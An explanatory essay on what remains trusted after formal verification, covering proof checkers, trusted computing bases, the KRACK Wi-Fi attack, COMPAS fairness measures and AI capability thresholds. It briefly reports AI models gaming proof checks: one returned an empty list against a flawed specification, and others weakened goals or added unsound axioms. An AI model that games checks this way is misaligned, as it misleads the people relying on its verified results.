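# Trust that remains after verification: specifications, checkers and trusted computing bases

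## What verification shows and what it takes on trust

Verification is checking, by proof, test or inspection, that a thing has a stated property. Chip makers verify arithmetic circuits, mathematicians verify proofs, and outside evaluators report that an AI system has passed their tests. A successful check gives good reason for more confidence, but it always relies on things that nobody checked or that somebody checked less strictly. Residual trust is what one must still believe without a check after verification succeeds. It remains even after formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a precisely written statement. Formal verification is a good place to start because its exactness makes the unchecked parts easier to see.

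A specification is a written statement of what a thing should do. For a program that sorts lists of numbers, a first attempt might require the output to be in ascending order for every input list. A test runs the program on one input, such as 3, 1, 2, and checks whether it returns the right answer, 1, 2, 3. A proof covers every input. Harrison (2008), in *Formal Proof*, explains the difference using a claim P(n), which a tester confirms for some values of n and a prover establishes for all of them. As a warning, he cites Fermat, who conjectured that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime, because this holds for n = 0 to 4. At n = 5 the number is divisible by 641.

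Proofs about programs are long and easy to get wrong, so people write them in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that checks each step. A proof assistant may contain a lot of code for finding proofs, but in many of them only a small part, the kernel, accepts or rejects a proof. The kernel applies fixed rules, such as the rule that concludes "q" from "p" and "if p then q". A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of something false. Suppose a programmer added the reverse rule, which concludes "p" from "q" and "if p then q". The kernel would then accept a proof that the list 1, 2 is empty, because the list is in order and any empty list is in order. That conclusion contradicts the fact that the list has two elements, and since any statement follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, the kernel could accept a proof of any statement.

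The trusted computing base is everything whose failure could make a verified claim false without the check revealing it. For the sorting program, it includes the kernel, the compiler (which turns the program's text into machine instructions) and the processor. Shao (2010), in *Certified Software*, uses a narrower definition that excludes hardware and human operators, because the theorem concerns only a formal model of the machine. That definition is consistent, but someone who wants to know whether the program will sort when it is actually run needs the broader one.

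### A sorting program that passes

The first specification requires the output to always be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies it, since an empty list has no two elements out of order. A sound proof assistant will rightly accept a proof that this program meets the specification, because the proof is correct.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) collects tasks in which a language model must write a program and prove that it meets a given specification. In one task, the program should sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required the result to be sorted and, for every x, that x is in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. The condition about occurring once is on the wrong side of "exactly when". If the result is empty, both sides are false for every x, so the requirement holds, and a language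 model returned the empty list with a valid proof. Any sorted selection from the input without repeats would also have passed.

The usual way to repair the specification for plain sorting is to also require that the output be a permutation (a rearrangement) of the input. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter on machine-checked proof, defines a sorting function f as correct if, for every list l, f(l) is sorted and is a permutation of l. A program that always returns the empty list now fails on every input except the empty list.

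The two conditions leave much unspecified. A program that tries the possible orders of its input until it finds an ascending one satisfies both. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so at a billion orders a second it could need 77 years. The conditions also don't limit the program's memory or stop it from sending a copy of the list to a stranger before returning the right answer. Some methods of proof establish only that the answer is right if the program finishes, and McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, notes that people sometimes prove separately that it does. The conditions may even allow more than one output. *Djinnlang* (2026), which describes a programming language with a language model in its compiler, also defines sorting through permutations, and there the model must prove that ≤ is a total order on the integers to show that sorting has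 a single result. Comparing surnames does not give a total order on customers, so two Smiths can appear in either order.

Computer scientists call this kind of specification functional correctness. Chajed's lecture notes *What is verification?* rank it as harder to prove than weaker properties, such as never reading outside an array, and easier than security and performance. Readability is hard even to formalize.

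Tests remain useful alongside a proof, since a single test on 3, 1, 2 would have exposed the empty-list program. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports a similar case. In different attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a condition on a program's output that was too weak, one that was too strong and one that was correct. The verifier accepted the program against all three, and only the test cases exposed the two faulty ones.

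### Six beliefs in one sentence

Harrison pictures the situation as a chain of four items: the actual requirements, the mathematical specification, the mathematical model and the actual system. The proof joins the two in the middle. Someone who hears "this system is verified" and relies on it is therefore believing several different things:

1. Whoever ordered the check chose the right property. A hospital that needs its patients in order of urgency gains little from a proof that the program sorts them by time of arrival.
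2. The formal statement expresses that property, as the statement in the duplicate-removal task did not.
3. The checker is sound.
4. The model matches the running system. A proof about whole numbers of any size may not hold on a machine that keeps them in 64 bits.
5. Someone really ran the check on this version of the program, including last week's small change.
6. Whoever reports the result is honest, and competent enough to know what it means.

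The proof supports none of these six beliefs. It links a formal statement to a model, and one needs all six to draw a conclusion about the program on one's own machine. McCarthy, an early proponent of program verification, similarly listed what can still be wrong after a successful proof: the machine, its manual, the compiler, the verifier and the specification. He left out the version and the reporter, presumably because he was thinking of programmers who check their own work.

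### Three arguments that trust cannot be removed

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem after its proof is written, as colleagues listen to the proof, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate, generalize and use it. A written proof can contain errors that experts miss. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, and neither group could find the other's error. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program verifications don't get the same scrutiny, so people must believe them blindly or not at all. Nobody will read 20,000 lines of shallow deduction about a 300-line program, and there is little reason to, since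 the result may not hold for a program that differs by even one line.

They also objected that what people want from a program is informal while the program is formal, and no formal proof can cover the step from one to the other. They doubted that a specification stays an independent standard in practice, because programmers revise it in light of the program's failures and revise the program in light of the specification. And they feared overconfidence. For example, the designers of Euclid, a language made for verification, had left out special provisions for run-time errors because they expected people to verify every Euclid program.

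De Millo and colleagues predicted that no verifier would ever pass a real-life program, but by 2008 Harrison could point to Leroy's machine-checked proof of a compiler for a large part of the C language. Harrison also argued that if proofs are too unreadable for people to check, a machine should check them. He cited Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem, which was accepted for eleven years, as evidence that the social process of checking proofs is weak. Leslie Lamport, commenting on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, says the critics of verification made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions.

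The point about the informal step has held up much better. Machine checking removes the need to read a proof, but someone still has to read the statement of the theorem. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, discuss seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of functional correctness. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand its main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

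The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that the phrase in his title relies on an ambiguity. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical cause of physical events, and knowledge of those is always empirical and uncertain. He concluded that a proof cannot guarantee how a running program will perform, even in theory.

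Fetzer's article drew furious letters. One of them, *Editorial Process Verification*, objected that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. The logician Barwise (1989), trying to calm the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, agreed with Fetzer that there is a gap between model and machine but thought he overstated its importance. Every piece of applied mathematics proves things about a model and depends on evidence that the model fits, and models of computers fit better than most. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes the claim that verification is impossible by noting that a real program can be proved in one step to meet a trivially true specification. The refutation works, but it also shows how little the word "verified" conveys without the specification. Fetzer later took a mild position in *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*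 (1990), accepting proofs as one method among several, which give relative and inconclusive evidence about performance.

The gap he described occurs in practice. Murray and van Oorschot cite row-hammer attacks, which change the contents of a memory cell without writing to it. Formal models commonly assume that only a write to a cell can change it. Such an attack can compromise a verified system even though the theorem remains true, because the theorem is about the model.

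Both critiques concern honest error. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, considered sabotage. A C compiler is a C program, so programmers build each new version with the previous one. Thompson starts with a harmless consequence. To make the compiler accept "\v" as a vertical tab, a programmer must once write in its source that "\v" means character 11. After compiling that version, the programmer can define "\v" in the source as "\v", and the number 11 remains only in the binary, the executable file.

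Thompson used the same method for an attack. He added code to the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the resulting program also accepted a password he knew. When the input was the compiler's own source, a second addition inserted both additions into the output. After compiling this version once, he could delete both additions from the source. Every compiler built from the clean source with the altered compiler would still contain them, and reading the source of either program would not expose the attack.

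After such an attack, a proof about the sorting program's source would still hold, but the machine would run something else. Proof assistants are compiled too, so they could be compromised in the same way. Thompson concluded that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting any statement about it. Programmers have since devised defences, such as rebuilding the compiler with an unrelated one and comparing the results, but these also require some trust.

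### Who checks the checker?

A program that checks proofs must itself be checked, and so must whatever checks it. McCarthy gave two answers to this regress. First, the verifier is a single program, so a great deal of human work on it is worthwhile if many people will use it. Second, its makers can use it to check a proof of its own correctness. He conceded that this second check is inconclusive in principle, but thought a bug was unlikely to take the one form that would make the verifier wrongly accept that proof. That seems right for accidental bugs, but a saboteur like Thompson would choose exactly that form.

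Designers of proof assistants have mostly tried to make the final checker small. Some systems write out the complete proof so that a much simpler program can recheck it, a property that Harrison calls the de Bruijn criterion. Others allow only the kernel to create theorems, so an error in the proof search code may waste time but cannot produce a false theorem. Shao suggests a checker small enough to write directly in assembly language and verify by hand, which would also remove the need to trust a compiler. These approaches don't provide certainty, but they reduce what must be trusted to something a person can read.

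Verification moves trust from the code to the assumptions behind the proof, which is still a real gain. Gerwin Klein, explaining the seL4 proof to a general audience, said it took 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", so an attacker or auditor now has to look at the assumptions instead. The number of lines is only a rough guide to how much has been gained. Shao observes that 200 lines of memory management may be less reliable than 2,000 lines of straightforward printing code. He also asks that independent third parties be able to validate whatever must still be trusted.

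Many people also have a reason to read a proof checker's kernel and try to break it, because every proof checked with it relies on it, and they still find bugs. De Millo and colleagues argued that verification would never attract such readers, because a stranger's verification is no use for anything else.

The reply works less well for the other beliefs. A kernel is shared, but someone has to examine each system's purpose and surroundings afresh. Barwise thought that many of the bugs in released programs arose because programmers failed to foresee how people would use them, and that modelling the computer was "a piece of cake" compared with modelling the user.

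## Listing what a verification claim takes for granted

The six beliefs behind "this system is verified" are general. To judge a particular claim, a reader needs a list of the specific things it depends on, such as a named compiler or a model of one kind of disk. Some teams publish this list, and a reader can draw one up when they don't. Learning to do this is easier with mathematics, because a theorem has no users and doesn't have to run on a computer.

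### Six reasons to doubt a finished proof

By 2014 there were formal proofs of three famous theorems whose ordinary proofs few people could check: the four-colour theorem, the Feit-Thompson theorem in group theory and the Kepler conjecture. Adams (2016), in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, pointed out that hardly anyone independent had examined them. He gave six ways in which such a project could fail to establish its result:

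1. Nobody can reproduce it. The files may not run to the end, or the claimed theorem may not be there when they do.
2. The formal statement is wrong, either in the theorem itself or in one of the definitions beneath it.
3. Someone has added axioms that contradict each other.
4. The proof assistant makes an unsound inference.
5. The screen misleads. In HOL Light, a proof assistant that writes "for all" as an exclamation mark, a user can name a variable "!y. y". A harmless theorem about that variable then looks like a proof that all numbers are equal.
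6. The parts don't fit together, because separate sessions defined the same term differently.

The sixth matters most for the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, about 74%. A grocer's pyramid of oranges reaches that density. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, but after five years the referees were only 99% certain of it. He then led the Flyspeck project, which completed a formal proof in 2014 after about 20 person-years of work.

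No single session of a proof assistant contained the whole proof. HOL Light checked the main text in one session. Checking some 23,000 inequalities took about 5,000 hours of computing, spread over roughly 600 parallel sessions. A second assistant, Isabelle, produced the program that lists the roughly 20,000 graphs the proof must consider. The main session proved that the conjecture holds if the list of graphs is complete and the inequalities are true. A separate routine checked that the 600 sessions had worked in compatible contexts and, in effect, added their results to the main session as one axiom. HOL Light's kernel cannot check that routine's work, so the list of things to trust must include both the routine and the step from Isabelle to HOL Light.

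Adams proposed that an auditor rerun such a project, record every basic inference, and replay the record in a second proof assistant that the auditor has good reason to trust. The auditor then examines only the end state of the second assistant (its display settings, its axioms, the final theorem and the definitions it depends on), so nobody has to read half a million lines of script.

Adams tried this only on the main text. The replay took six hours in HOL Zero, a small proof assistant from his own company, added no axioms and ended in the same theorem. He then read the formal statement of the conjecture: for any packing there is a constant c such that, for every radius r of at least 1, a ball of radius r contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the spheres' centres. The spheres have radius 1, so dividing by r³ gives the density, and the error c/r approaches zero as r grows. He also found the definition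 of a packing correct, since it requires any two centres to be at least 2 apart. He did not go on to read the definitions of ball, distance and counting. He said his audit was not independent because he had worked on Flyspeck himself. The audit shows that the method works on a very large proof, but it did not check the joins between sessions.

### Drawing up a list for software

For a verified program, the list again starts with the theorem. The first entries are the axioms it depends on and the definitions its statement uses, which Rocq, for example, can print. Next come all the unproved translations between the model in the theorem and the physical machine. *QED at Large*, a 2020 survey of verified software, reports three headings that Kumar proposed for such a list: formal models of parts of the system, such as the processor; parts that have no model, such as the linker; and the tools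 that check the proofs. The specification needs a separate heading.

The list is more useful if it also notes who could act on each assumption. Murray and van Oorschot distinguish conditions the operator controls, hypotheses about the hardware, and expectations about attackers. For example, one proof about information flow between separated programs on the seL4 operating-system kernel assumes that the operator has disabled device interrupts, so drivers must poll their devices instead. If the operator leaves interrupts on, that theorem no longer applies, but seL4's other theorems still do. Missing assumptions are harder to find than wrong ones, as when seL4 failed to clear a piece of processor state that its hardware model had left out.

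*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) gives a good list of the assumptions behind a verified gate that decides which web requests to let through. It numbers nine assumptions and gives the scope of each and what the developers did about it. Six apply wherever the code runs, and three apply only when it runs on seL4. In the ninth, the paper acknowledges that the seL4 used contains unverified start-up code and drivers and "is not the fully verified seL4 configuration". A reader told only that the gate runs on seL4 would probably have assumed that it was.

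Other people can build on a good list of assumptions. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, searched Leroy's verified C compiler part by part for places where an error could produce wrong code. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) cites their analysis, and the platform's developers avoid every CompCert extension that lacks a proof.

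### Three lists side by side

The seL4 team lists its proofs' assumptions on a web page, *What the Proofs Assume*. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching, with AI agents writing the proofs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) verifies Rust code for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. The figures for seL4's size come from *seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010) and the team's web page.

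| | seL4 | xv6 (Kaashoek and Zeldovich) | SymCrypt in Rust (Ho and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | The C code meets an abstract specification; on some processors, so does the binary. Further proofs cover integrity and confidentiality. | For a range of shell commands, the console shows only permitted output, even across power failures. | The code computes what the published standards prescribe and never stops with a run-time error. |
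| Not proved | Absence of leaks through timing | That any output ever appears; that processes cannot leak data to each other | Absence of leaks through timing and other side channels |
| Trusted | Assembly code, boot code, cache management, hardware, devices that write to memory directly, the provers | Models of the processor, memory, devices and power failures; the tools that bring the processor model and the binary into Rocq; Rocq's kernel | The Rust compiler; Charon and Aeneas, which translate Rust into Lean; Lean's kernel and two compiled proof methods; models of library functions and processor instructions; the formal version of each standard |
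| Removed, and how | Compiler and linker: automatic tools verify their output. | Compiler, assembler and linker: the theorem is about the bytes of the finished binary. | The proofs and intermediate lemmas that AI agents wrote: Lean's kernel checks them. |
| Size in lines | 8,700 of C and 600 of assembler in 2010. Trusted: about 340 of ARM assembly and 1,200 of boot code | 6,657 of C and assembly, 1.6 million of Rocq. Trusted: 4,627 of definitions and 21,212 of processor model | 16,680 of Rust, 237,160 of Lean. Trusted: 2,827 of core specification |

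The three teams dealt with the compiler differently. The seL4 team first trusted it and later used tools to compare its output with the C code. The team now trusts those tools instead, and concedes that two of them, the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, give less assurance than Isabelle. Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't need to trust the compiler because they proved their theorem about the binary. However, proofs broke each time they changed the source and recompiled, because addresses moved. Few people would tolerate repairing proofs that often, but the agents did it in a median of 35 minutes. Ho and colleagues still trust the Rust compiler.

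Ho and colleagues no longer need to trust the author of the proofs. But they report that AI models still try to cheat by weakening a goal or adding an unsound assumption, so people have to review the theorem statements carefully. Agents need a person's approval to edit specifications or axioms while working on a proof. The team also had to describe 133 processor instructions and basic operations. It wrote Rust models of 122 of them, mostly by transcribing the manufacturers' manuals, and could then test the models against real processors. It wrote axioms for the other 11.

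A fourth way to shorten the list is to join two proofs. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) proves that a processor design leaks through its timing only what a written contract permits. It combines this with a proof that a program keeps its secrets out of everything the contract lets the processor leak. The contract is the conclusion of one proof and a premise of the other, so the combined theorem does not mention it. An error in the contract could make either proof useless on its own, but it cannot make the combined theorem false.

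Two entries on the seL4 list are unusually frank. The first concerns virtual memory, the mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's memory, which also affects how the kernel reads its own. The proof assumes that the kernel's memory behaves normally, and the team justifies this by proving certain conditions. But the proof assistant doesn't ensure that the set of conditions is complete, and the team tells readers "you have to trust us" on this. The second entry says the confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every information channel, which the team says it knows is false. The entry is still useful because the team states what the false assumption affects. Secrets may leak through timing, but the proofs of correctness and integrity do not depend on the assumption.

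### Why line counts mislead

The table can't be used to rank the three systems, because the figures in its last row measure different things. The seL4 figure is for code that nobody has proved correct, and the other two are mostly for definitions. The SymCrypt figure leaves out the Rust compiler, Charon and Aeneas, all of which Ho and colleagues trust. None of the figures includes a proof assistant, or the assumption that the processor works, which can't be counted in lines.

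Even a fair count would be a poor measure of the damage one line can do. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of a programmer who wants to declare in Rocq, as an axiom, that an outside constant, a natural number n, satisfies n < 10, but leaves out the 1 and types n < 0. No natural number is below 0, so the axiom is a contradiction and Rocq will accept a proof of anything.

A smaller checker can also be easier to fool. Adams counted about 2,300 lines in HOL Light's core and 3,900 in HOL Zero's. Yet HOL Light let a user's script change the stored name of the constant "true" to that of "false", derive a falsehood and change the name back. HOL Zero copies such names so that scripts cannot alter them. To show how hard a similar trick can be to spot, Adams printed a Flyspeck lemma that he had made false by changing an exponent from 2 to 4. He challenged readers to find out why HOL Light had accepted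 it. Adams, whose company produces HOL Zero, considers it the more trustworthy of the two.

The largest trusted item in the xv6 proof is the 21,212-line processor model adopted by RISC-V International, the body behind that processor standard. Kaashoek and Zeldovich modelled shared memory and the rest of the machine themselves, in about 1,200 lines. While working on the proof, they found an error in the processor model. Tests showed that their first memory model was also wrong, because it ruled out an order of reads and writes that occurs in practice. Knowing who else uses an item, how people have tested it and what depends on it is more informative than knowing its size.

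### An inventory for xv6

In the simplest case of the xv6 theorem, a user types "echo hello world", and the console may then show only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. Someone who wants to rely on this could fill in the following form.

| Item | Who vouches for it | How they tested it | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement of permitted output | Kaashoek and Zeldovich | They ran xv6 and saw that it does print the words. | The proof may permit bad behaviour. An earlier theorem about crashes assumed a fresh disk at every restart, so it said nothing about saved files. |
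| The processor model | RISC-V International | Comparison with an emulator, a simulated processor and a physical chip; the proof work exposed one error. | The kernel may mishandle memory on a real chip. |
| The translation of that model into Rocq | The developers of Sail, the language of the model | The same comparisons; the sister translation into Lean had an error in "and" and "or". | The theorem is about a different processor. |
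| The shared-memory model | Kaashoek and Zeldovich | Tests led them to replace the first version. | Two processor cores may both enter code meant for one at a time. |
| The disk model | Kaashoek and Zeldovich | Tests showed that a disk may carry out requests in a different order; they changed the model. | Files may be lost or damaged. |
| The script that copies the binary into Rocq | Kaashoek and Zeldovich | A reader can compare the copy with the binary byte by byte. | The theorem is about a different program. |
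| Rocq's kernel and three axioms | Rocq's developers for the kernel; the axioms are a standard one and two from the processor model | Rocq lists the axioms; an agent has since ported the proofs to Lean, which has its own kernel. | The theorem may be false. |
| The installed binary is the one in the proof | Whoever installs it | The installer compares the files; rerunning the whole proof takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. | The theorem does not apply. |
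| The machine behaves like the models | The chip maker and the operator | 77 test cases, not all of which could run on every machine | Any of the failures above, with no error in the proof |

The last row has the least support. The 77 tests found 35 differences between the models and the three machines. Some were harmless, some led to corrections, and some remain. For example, the processor model has one fixed design for the cache of address translations, and real chips may use others. The one physical chip in the tests, the JH7110, lacks some registers that xv6 uses. It also cannot update certain page-table flags by itself, which the verified kernel expects the hardware to do. A prospective user would have to find a chip with these features and run the tests on it.

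## Deciding which properties to check

Kaashoek and Zeldovich chose to prove that xv6 shows only permitted output, but not to prove that it ever shows output. A proof assistant can't be used to determine whether another property would have mattered more to the system's users. People choose the property before the check starts and often don't record the alternatives, so anyone who relies on the result has to examine that choice separately.

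### The property missing from a Wi-Fi proof

WPA2 is a widely used security protocol for Wi-Fi. In its first stage, the four-way handshake, a client such as a laptop and an access point such as a router agree on a fresh key, which they then use to encrypt their traffic. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) formally proves that the handshake and the protocols around it authenticate the two parties to each other and keep the key secret, even from an attacker who can alter and replay messages.

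Other researchers had proved the encryption secure, provided that nonces never repeat. A nonce is a number that a device should use only once with a given key. The device computes a string of bits k from the key and the nonce, and sends the message m as m ⊕ k, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If the device repeats a nonce, it also repeats k, and an eavesdropper can combine m₁ ⊕ k with m₂ ⊕ k to get m₁ ⊕ m₂. An eavesdropper who knows or guesses one message can then read the other. WPA2 takes its nonces from a counter that starts at zero when the client installs the key and rises with every message, so no nonce repeats unless something resets the counter.

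In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a way to reset the nonce counter. When the client receives the third message of the handshake, it installs the key and confirms this with a fourth message. An attacker between the client and the access point blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third again. The client then reinstalls the key, which sets the counter back to zero, and its next messages repeat nonces. The attacker can decrypt traffic without learning the key, so the attack doesn't contradict the theorem that the key is secret.

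Nobody had stated that the handshake must guarantee that a client never uses a nonce twice with the same key. The encryption proofs assumed this property, but the handshake proof did not establish it. The joined proofs in Granite leave no such gap. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that people had closely examined the handshake and the encryption, but apparently not how the two connect.

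Whoever chooses a property also has to choose a model in which it can fail, so stating the missing property would not have been enough. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, found three simplifications in the 2005 proof, any one of which hides the attack. The proof left out the encryption layer. It modelled only one of the protocol's counters and stated that it always increases, which isn't true of every device that follows the standard. It treated each handshake as a fixed sequence of steps, without the repetitions that reset a counter. In such a model a client never installs a key twice, so a proof that nonces don't repeat would probably have succeeded and given false assurance.

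Cremers and colleagues dealt with this by making the attacker stronger. In their model, an attacker who sees two different messages under the same key and nonce learns the key at once. They then proved that the key stays secret. This resembles the 2005 result, but it now requires a proof that nonces don't repeat, which was the hardest part. The proof holds only for the patched protocol, in which a client doesn't reset the nonce of a key it has already installed. To understand "the key is secret", a reader therefore needs to know what the attacker can do as well as what the theorem states.

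### Two fairness properties that exclude each other

Nobody had a reason to oppose the missing Wi-Fi property once somebody had named it, but in other cases people propose several reasonable properties that no system can satisfy together. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a high-risk score. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for both groups, since about the same share of high-scoring defendants reoffended in each.

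Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they occur together. Four quantities describe how the tool performs on a group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk score who reoffend.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders who had a high-risk score.
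- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders who had a high-risk score.

They always satisfy

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR.

To see why, take a group of N people. Of the pN who reoffend, the tool flags TPR × pN. These people make up a share PPV of everyone it flags, so it also wrongly flags TPR × pN × (1−PPV)/PPV others. Dividing that number by the (1−p)N people who don't reoffend gives the relation.

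Suppose a tool flags people as likely to reoffend, and its positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate (TPR) are both 0.8 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 400 of them and 100 of the other 500, so its false positive rate is 20%. In the second group, 200 people reoffend. The tool flags 160 of them and 40 of the other 800, so its false positive rate is 5%. A person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though PPV and TPR are the same in both.

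The tool's makers could lower the first group's false positive rate to 5% without changing PPV, but only by lowering that group's TPR to 0.2. The tool would then miss 80% of the reoffenders in the first group and 20% in the other. When PPV is equal and base rates differ, the two groups can't have the same false positive and false negative rates unless the tool produces no false positives or flags no reoffenders.

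In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova used, from one Florida county, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the positive predictive value and true positive rate were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The tool also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than white reoffenders, which widened the gap.

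An auditor could verify either property and truthfully report that COMPAS had passed or failed a fairness test, but this would not settle whether Northpointe or ProPublica had chosen the better test. That depends partly on how courts use the score. If a high score leads to a longer sentence, unequal false positive rates mean that more people in one group serve extra time for crimes they would not have committed. If it leads to extra support, the same imbalance does less harm and may even be welcome. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The cutoff for a high score is also a choice. ProPublica counted scores above 4 on a ten-point scale as high. Some critics thought this was too low and proposed 7, but the error rates differed between the groups at both cutoffs.

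### Choosing dangers and thresholds for AI

AI developers also decide what to test for and where to put the cutoff. Anthropic tests its Claude models against thresholds in its own Responsible Scaling Policy and publishes the results in reports called system cards. It has separately proposed a policy framework to governments. *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between* (Parra-Orlandoni, 2026) reports that this framework names biological misuse, cyberattack, loss of control and automated AI research as catastrophic threats. These choices are plausible, but the tests cannot show that the list is complete.

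A company can also recognize a danger that its rules don't require it to act on. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to partners doing defensive security work. According to *Section 1* of a published summary of the model's system card, the reason was the model's hacking ability, not a requirement of Anthropic's scaling policy. A company that did only what that policy required could have released the model to everyone.

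In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

It matters whether the higher threshold concerns replacing experts or helping them. Anthropic judged that the earlier Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It would have crossed a threshold defined by such help. Both properties are reasonable to worry about, and a test for one doesn't show whether a model has the other.

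In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants used the model on scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria, and graders marked their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

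One measure nearly doubled and another stayed low, and the phrase "functionally replace" doesn't determine how to weigh them. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed the threshold, but asks what higher number would have counted as crossing it. He expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the failures that now hold these models back, and doubts that the tests will catch such a step change in advance. This worry seems fair, because a test measures what today's participants can get out of the model with today's methods, and a better method could appear after the release.

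*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous model, reached the related conclusion that most of Anthropic's case depended on the model failing to supply good judgment and expert-level ideas in exercises with human participants. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* objects to judging such evidence against a single final threshold, because the lack of one necessary ability then counts as a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. The essay proposes intermediate levels, announced in advance, at which a developer must respond or justify not responding. Anthropic could, for example, have committed to extra safeguards once the graders' estimate passed ten working days, and Mythos 5.2 would have triggered them. Somebody would still have to choose the number ten, but before seeing the result.

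By contrast, the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2* of the same summary of the Mythos Preview card. An overall assessment can account for a danger that no threshold covers, but it is harder for an outsider to show that the assessment is wrong.

### Finding properties that nobody has stated

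Hazard analysis is a systematic way to look for missing properties. Engineers start with a loss they want to prevent, list the ways in which the system could cause it, and turn each way into a property that rules it out. They can also go through the system step by step and ask what happens if a step fails to occur, occurs twice or occurs too late. For WPA2, asking what happens when the client receives the third message twice leads straight to the attack. If the loss is that a stranger reads the traffic, the start of the analysis might look like this:

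| How it could happen | Property that rules it out | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger learns the key. | The key stays secret. | He and colleagues, in a simplified model; Cremers and colleagues, in a fuller one |
| A client uses a nonce twice with the same key. | Nonces never repeat under one key. | Cremers and colleagues, for the patched design |
| A Wi-Fi chip keeps sending data after the client has disconnected. | A disconnected device stops sending. | Neither team; some chips had this flaw, known as Kr00k |
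| The key leaks through timing or another side channel. | Nothing an outsider can measure depends on the key. | Neither team |

The result of a hazard analysis depends on what the analysts think to include. The Wi-Fi standard has more than 3,000 pages, and its power-saving sleep mode doesn't look relevant to secrecy. But Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) showed in *Release the Kraken* that combining sleep-mode messages with handshake messages could again make clients reinstall a key, this time the one for group traffic. The attack bypassed both the official fix and the countermeasures they had proposed a year earlier. They had discovered key reinstallation attacks and still missed this route, so a team that had never heard of such attacks would probably miss more. Hazard analysis also doesn't resolve conflicts between properties. For COMPAS, it would list wrongly flagged defendants and unreliable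 scores as hazards, but it wouldn't settle the choice between them.

Outsiders can propose properties that the developers didn't consider or didn't want to test, as ProPublica did, but they need access. Green blames the IEEE, which issues the Wi-Fi standard, for drafting it in private meetings and making it hard to obtain. An IEEE programme gave researchers free copies, but only six months after publication, by which time manufacturers had built the standard into their products. The formal-methods company Galois agrees in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* that charging for standards discourages scientists from examining them. Even with access, outsiders may be late; twelve years passed between the handshake proof and the attack. For AI models, the independence of outside evaluators also needs checking, and developers don't have to adopt the properties that evaluators propose.

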